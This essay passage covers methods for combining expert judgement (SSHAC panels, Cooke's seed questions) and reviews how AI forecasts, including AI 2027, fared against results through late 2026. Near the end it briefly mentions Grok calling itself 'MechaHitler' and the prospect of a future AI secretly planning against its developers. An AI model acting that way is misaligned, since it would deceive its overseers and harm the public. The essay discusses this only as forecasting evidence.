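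Their procedure separates jobs that experts often mix up. A proponent argues for a hypothesis. An evaluator questions the proponents, considers the data and decides how much credibility each hypothesis deserves. An integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person can do more than one of these jobs at different stages, but has to know which one she is doing. In AI 2027, by contrast, the same people argued for the forecast and decided which of the reviewers' objections to accept.

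For the most contentious questions, the integrator also leads a panel's discussions. Each panel member first evaluates the hypotheses herself, then tells the integrator what she thinks the wider community of informed specialists would conclude if it had studied the same evidence. The panel doesn't have to agree. If well-informed specialists divide 70 to 30 between two accounts of a fault, the result should include both in roughly those proportions. The committee wanted to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of informed opinion, and it thought the search for one correct interpretation had caused much of the earlier trouble. Later versions call for the range of technically defensible interpretations, so the integrator no longer has to guess what absent colleagues think.

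Peer reviewers do not take part in this process, but the committee strongly recommended that they follow it as it happens. A reviewer who arrives at the end can correct an equation but can do little about a workshop in which one confident speaker persuaded everyone else.

Budnitz and colleagues also wanted experts to be clear about what they were uncertain of. In an earlier study of the Peach Bottom reactor, a panel had assigned probabilities to five pressures at which the containment building might fail. Those probabilities could describe uncertainty about an unknown but fixed breaking point, or variation in the breaking point from one accident to the next. Panel members interpreted the question differently and argued about it at length. More research can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, so an average that mixes the two kinds of answer is hard to use.

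Integrators normally give the evaluators equal weight, but they may reduce the influence of an extreme view that the wider community would not support. This prevents one extreme view from determining the design of a power plant, but it also means that a lone expert who is right may have little influence unless she persuades the evaluators during the discussions.

The committee would consider the guidance successful if different teams using it got comparable results, with a good deal of overlap. It also hoped the results would remain stable for five to ten years. These are reasonable goals for a regulator, which can't have a plant redesigned every time a new panel gives its judgement. But they test reliability rather than accuracy, because two teams that faithfully represent the views of the same mistaken community will also agree.

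The full procedure is expensive and slow. A National Academies review panel expected almost nobody to use it except for major critical facilities, and the committee itself described three cheaper levels. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts have since applied the approach to many natural hazards. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance.

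### Testing the experts with seed questions

The earthquake committee judged experts by their reasoning and their standing among colleagues. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed measuring their performance instead. In the "classical model" he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer the questions under study along with seed questions. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

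For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two intervals between her values and 5% above her highest.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten seed questions.

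| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 45% | 5 | 2 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Above the highest value | 5% | 1 | 3 |

Ben's ranges should have missed about one answer in ten, and they missed six. To measure how far each expert's results depart from the expected shares, the model uses the formula

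D = Σ s × ln(s / p),

where s is the actual share in an interval and p is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing. D is 0.075 for Ana and 0.751 for Ben. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 1.5 and 15.0. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance, which analysts approximate with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ana scores 0.68 and Ben 0.0018.

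A calibration score can't be the whole test, because an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they tell nobody anything. The model therefore also gives an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates her probability in a small part of the possible range. Suppose all the answers are percentages and, to keep the arithmetic short, Ana always gives 20, 50 and 80 while Ben always gives 45, 50 and 55. The score uses the same formula as before, but now compares the probability in each interval with the interval's share of the scale from 0 to 100:

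- Ana: 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.20) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.30) = 0.23
- Ben: 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.45) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.05) = 1.76

In real studies, analysts usually take the scale from the experts' own lowest and highest answers and extend it a little at both ends.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is about 0.15 for Ana and 0.003 for Ben. Ana gets 98% of the weight and Ben 2%. Ben's answers are nearly eight times as informative as Ana's, but that doesn't make up for his calibration score, which is almost 400 times lower. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score. If it were 0.05, Ben would get no weight.

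Ana and Ben would have done quite well with equal weights too. An equal mixture of their distributions has a 90% range from about 22 to 78, which is slightly narrower than Ana's and would probably have contained the same nine answers. Whether scoring experts is worthwhile therefore depends on how real panels perform.

### Do performance weights work on new questions?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and test the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them.

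Robert Clemen, a specialist in decision analysis, had objected to this kind of test in 2008 because a forecast that weights experts by their answers to ten questions will look good on those same ten. When he left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest and tested the combined forecast on the missing question, the advantage of performance weights was no longer clear.

Cooke replied that leaving out single questions is unfair to performance weights, because it gives experts the most influence on the questions they answer badly. Ben's calibration score, for example, is 0.0018 with all the questions included. It rises to 0.0085 if the analysts leave out a question that his range missed, and falls to 0.0007 if they leave out one that his range got right.

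Colson and Cooke reduced this problem by holding back a fifth of the seed questions at a time and averaging the results over every possible choice of that fifth. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were roughly twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was about three quarters as high.

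So the benefit is mainly narrower ranges. A company choosing between two investments may welcome them, but an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall may prefer the wider range, because a flood outside the forecast range would cost far more than extra concrete.

### Morgan's warnings

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University spent decades eliciting probabilities from scientists, often about climate change. In his 2014 PNAS paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, he defended the practice but warned against treating it as a cheap alternative to research. He thought organisers should first gather the best available evidence and analysis, and turn to elicitation only if these leave too much uncertainty for a decision that can't wait. A proper study can take months or years to prepare.

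Morgan also distinguished knowing a subject from being able to predict it. For some questions, nobody may know enough to make an informed prediction, and even a careful interview will then produce precise numbers based on little knowledge.

He still insisted on numbers, because people can use the same word to mean very different probabilities. In one exercise with advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the lowest probability that participants would call "likely" varied by a factor of more than a thousand.

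People tend to make their numerical ranges too narrow. Morgan reproduced the results of 21 studies with more than 8,000 questions, in which the true value should have fallen outside people's ranges 2% of the time but usually did so far more often. He recommended asking experts for the highest and lowest values first, then having them explain how the true value could lie outside that range, so that they don't start from a best guess and add a little on each side.

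Morgan was also cautious about combining experts' answers. An average may be useful when experts disagree about a quantity, but when they disagree about how the world works, he preferred to run the analysis separately for each view and see whether the decision changes. Suppose one expert thinks AI research will soon run out of computing power and another thinks AI systems will find ways around the shortage. Averaging their dates gives a year that neither theory predicts. A government might learn more from finding out that both theories support better security at AI companies.

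### How far can seed questions reach?

Seed questions are most useful when answering them takes the same knowledge as answering the real ones. In the 1990s, experts in a joint American and European study of nuclear accidents estimated how a radioactive plume would spread. No expert had seen such an accident, but wind carries harmless tracers much as it carries radioactive particles. Researchers had released tracers into the air and measured where they went, so the organisers could use those results for seed questions.

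Test questions are a weaker check on expert forecasts of events that might involve new mechanisms. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's model with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets could raise sea levels by 2100 and beyond. An expert's answers about past measurements can show whether she understands the data and how honestly she states her uncertainty. They are less informative about whether she is right that a warming ice sheet could start to collapse in a way nobody has yet observed.

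For an AI scenario, the organisers could ask how many advanced chips a manufacturer will ship next quarter, how the next model will score on a particular test, or how long skilled intruders will need to break into a company's network during an exercise. Experts who do badly on such questions have probably been overconfident about the scenario's early chapters too. But two experts could do equally well and still give the scenario's ending probabilities of 1% and 50%, because the chip shipments have no bearing on what they disagree about. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about the superforecasters' records.

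Seed questions also can't reveal what an expert has left out. An expert might give perfectly calibrated failure rates for every valve and pump in a reactor without thinking of a fire that disables them all. The nuclear engineers had to find such gaps by studying accidents and near-accidents, but scenario authors have few of those to study.

Even when seed questions resemble the real ones, organisers need to check that skill at answering them carries over, and they can't check this for a hard-to-test event. They can still ask separate seed questions about chips, security and politics, and publish each reviewer's scores on a subject next to her comments on it. Readers would then know that the reviewer who approved the passage on the theft had been tested on security, and that nobody had been tested on how a superintelligence would behave.

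## How have expert forecasts of AI fared as results came in?

In the AI forecasts that can now be checked, experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated what AI systems would soon be able to do, while the AI 2027 team expected somewhat too much too early. Then, in November 2026, an outside assessment suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than the team had projected in its scenario.

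### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest samples come from surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 with those of 2,778 in the autumn of 2023. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 respondents collectively gave this an even chance by 2060, and the 2023 respondents by 2047, 13 years earlier. The surveys were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between.

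Other respondents, picked at random, were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their combined answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time, but the two dates in the 2023 survey were 69 years apart. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none of them could notice the contradiction.

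Grace and colleagues warned that specialists often forecast their own subject badly, and that they knew of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents. Nobody can check either date for decades. But a policymaker who hears that thousands of AI researchers expect full automation in a certain year should ask which question they answered, because the wording affected the answers more than all the developments in AI between the two surveys did.

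### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people with better forecasting credentials and had them debate their forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

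The arguments did little to bring the AI experts and superforecasters closer together. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given the scores that AI systems achieved probabilities of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters 7% to 20%.

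The experts were less wrong each time. However, all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They also provide little evidence about the dispute over extinction, which is mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 people did. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The respondents' views were much closer to those of the AI 2027 team than to those of the conference researchers.

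| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
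| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the task was easier than the starting values suggest. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The organisers later added those figures.

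The forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though few people expected faster progress than they did. Their outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that some respondents assumed would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions have resolved, all as yes. The median forecasts had been 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would earn. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents by, but their written reasons help explain the low forecast for weapons.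 A model could reach the higher rating either by helping experts develop new threats or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents thought both unlikely, and they were wrong about the second.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can forecast rapid progress on benchmarks and still believe that benchmarks are little help in predicting when AI will transform the economy. The results therefore did almost nothing to settle the disagreement about timelines, which readers of AI 2027 care about most.

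### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys cannot be used to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore began surveying a standing panel in 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The others were economists or worked in industry or at policy think tanks.

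In that wave, in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. A question like this can be answered yes early but not no until 2040, so we can find out that experts were too cautious much sooner than we can find out that they were too optimistic.

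By the spring of 2026, the panel expected AI to have a larger effect on society than it had forecast the previous summer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

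Some of the panel's short-term forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can usually complete, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, so even at METR's older, slower rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours by about February 2027. It may become hard to tell whether it has, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR was finding such capabilities harder to measure.

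The median expert forecast of 2050 that the institute reports for artificial general intelligence assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the year by which they thought such agreement as likely as not to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament they had been far more sceptical, giving a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 45.5% (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The comparison is rough because the questions differ and only about a dozen experts answered the earlier one, but the superforecasters seem to have moved towards the experts' dates rather than the reverse.

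Even professional forecasters can misreport such results. One early question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled each of several scenarios. The institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but the two can differ greatly. Someone who is sure that 25% of the panel will choose rapid progress may think there is no chance that a majority will. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal, the critic of AI 2027's timelines model, explained the error. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from the superforecasters' company Good Judgment, makes a similar complaint about the summary of a later wave, on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

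De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. A year earlier, De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

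The AI 2027 team put many numbers into its story so that it could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the story. They put overall progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

One of the scenario's misses was SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the rise was less than a fifth of what was predicted. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

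The overall figure depends a good deal on how the authors combined the figures for their 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors instead grouped the predictions by subject before combining them, which gave 58 to 66%. This was sensible, since computing power would otherwise have counted seven times, and it made their own scenario look worse.

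The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the timelines model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that the team had put on its website.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The team's own grade was only 17% for AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the second half of the story. That grade was low partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. A reply from the AI 2027 side pointed out that revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since risen above the prediction.

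The predictions without numbers are harder to grade, and the authors graded them themselves. They admitted that one prediction, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, had already been true at publication. They also reported that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine in the story. One commenter complained that they had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how frequent the updates would be. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader who checked the story's mid-2025 predictions had concluded that the world was only about a month behind.

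In August the team raised its estimate from 65% to between 70 and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. The estimate rose partly because progress was faster and partly because the team had dropped the older benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and some about computing power. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the team's biggest error was about public attention, the same subject on which the AI Digest respondents' forecasts had been too high. The team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, but the survey it used showed no change.

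The authors use this pace to calculate new dates for the rest of the scenario, which was published about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the events of those 21 months would take 32 months and end in December 2027. At 75%, they would take 28 months and end in August. This assumes that everything in the scenario slows down by the same proportion and that the slowdown stays constant. Within three months, there was reason to doubt both assumptions.

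### The authors' dates move out and back

When AI 2027 came out, its authors already expected events to happen somewhat later than in the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Their forecasts moved later still during 2025. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November, partly because of corrections to the timelines model and partly because METR found in a controlled trial that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

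In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The table shows the median forecasts for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
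| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the team preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the part of the factor above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. However, Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and their answers over time suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would put it in early 2027. The forecast depends heavily on how well people can judge their own productivity, and in METR's trial the programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

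Kokotajlo extrapolated uplift, revenue and time horizons separately, and was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. This made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and had partly taken his doubling time from Lifland and Greenblatt. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously confirming its existing beliefs.

On 10 November the team changed its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland had given the automated coder, a less advanced milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. The team also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all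 white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which fits 2 to the power of 0.8. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of AI 2027.

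In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4%. So either something quite unlikely had happened, or the model or METR's estimate was wrong. The team looked for faults in its model and reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate is very uncertain. If AI's share of the acceleration is held at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a multiplier between 1.2 and 2.4.

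Outsiders can do little to narrow this range. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. One reviewer with inside access changed the forecast more than any number of outsiders commenting on a draft could have, but readers have to take that reviewer's judgement largely on trust.

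The team again used several methods that gave similar dates, mostly between February 2027 and mid-2028. One method extrapolates reported uplift, another uses an Anthropic graph of how much of its research it has automated, and a third keeps only the runs of the team's model that match METR's estimate. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff and METR have misread the same events, most of these dates will be wrong together, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

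Other forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction as the team at around the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The dates alone cannot show whether they were responding sensibly to the same news or to one another.

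### What the early chapters reveal about the later ones

Kokotajlo checks whether events are following the story and, if they are, adjusts its speed. This makes sense for later chapters that depend on the same quantities as the early ones. The superhuman coder's date depends on how quickly AI improves and how much it helps with its own development, and there is now evidence about both. METR's estimate is especially relevant because it concerns the feedback loop that turns fast progress into explosive progress. But a multiplier of 1.7 doesn't show that the loop can eventually produce a century of research in a year. The bottlenecks that Steve Newman predicted could still appear later.

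The passage on the theft of Agent-2 has had mixed results. In the story, China's best models are about six months behind. In August the team estimated a real gap of about four months by one measure, but thought this estimate might be too low. It still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's computing power. It did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the security level OpenBrain has by then in the story, and weaker security would make a theft easier. But the national consolidation of Chinese AI, which motivates the theft in the story, had still not happened.

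The 75% speed figure doesn't apply to decisions by governments and company boards, or to the goals of a superhuman AI. The scenario does make one early prediction about misbehaviour, that AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user provoked them. The team named a possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but could not decide whether it counted, because users had partly prompted it. Either way, a chatbot's offensive posts are poor evidence about whether a later system would secretly plan against its developers.

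Suppose two reviewers both give a 30% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by 2028. One thinks a catastrophe is 70% likely to follow if it does, and the other thinks 5%. Their overall estimates for this route to catastrophe are 21% and 1.5%. If the AI researcher then arrives, the estimates rise to 70% and 5%. Both reviewers have good reason to worry more, but they still disagree by a factor of 14.

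### Did the reviewers make AI 2027 more accurate?

None of these results compares a scenario that experts reviewed with one they didn't. AI 2027's grade applies to the published text, and no one has graded a version written without the experts' comments.

Jan Kulveit's bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like* is the closest available comparison between scenarios written with and without extensive expert review. Kokotajlo wrote the earlier scenario in 2021, without the team and 100 reviewers he had for AI 2027. But he also had four years less experience and was looking further ahead, so the outcome of the bet will not show how much the reviewers contributed.

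Good criticism can also make a forecast less accurate. The most detailed outside forecast before publication came from FutureSearch, whose median for the superhuman coder was 2033. titotal found real errors in the timelines model, and the replacement that the team released in December 2025 was better built and gave 2032 for the automation of coding. If AI does overtake human researchers in 2027, the original model will have given the better date despite its faults. Its arithmetic would still be wrong, but its errors would have pushed the date in the right direction by chance, which no reviewer could have known at the time.

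Scenario authors could measure the effect of review directly by recording their probabilities before sending out a draft and again after reading the comments, then scoring both sets as results come in. The AI 2027 team already keeps a public record of how its forecasts change, so it would only need to add when comments arrived.
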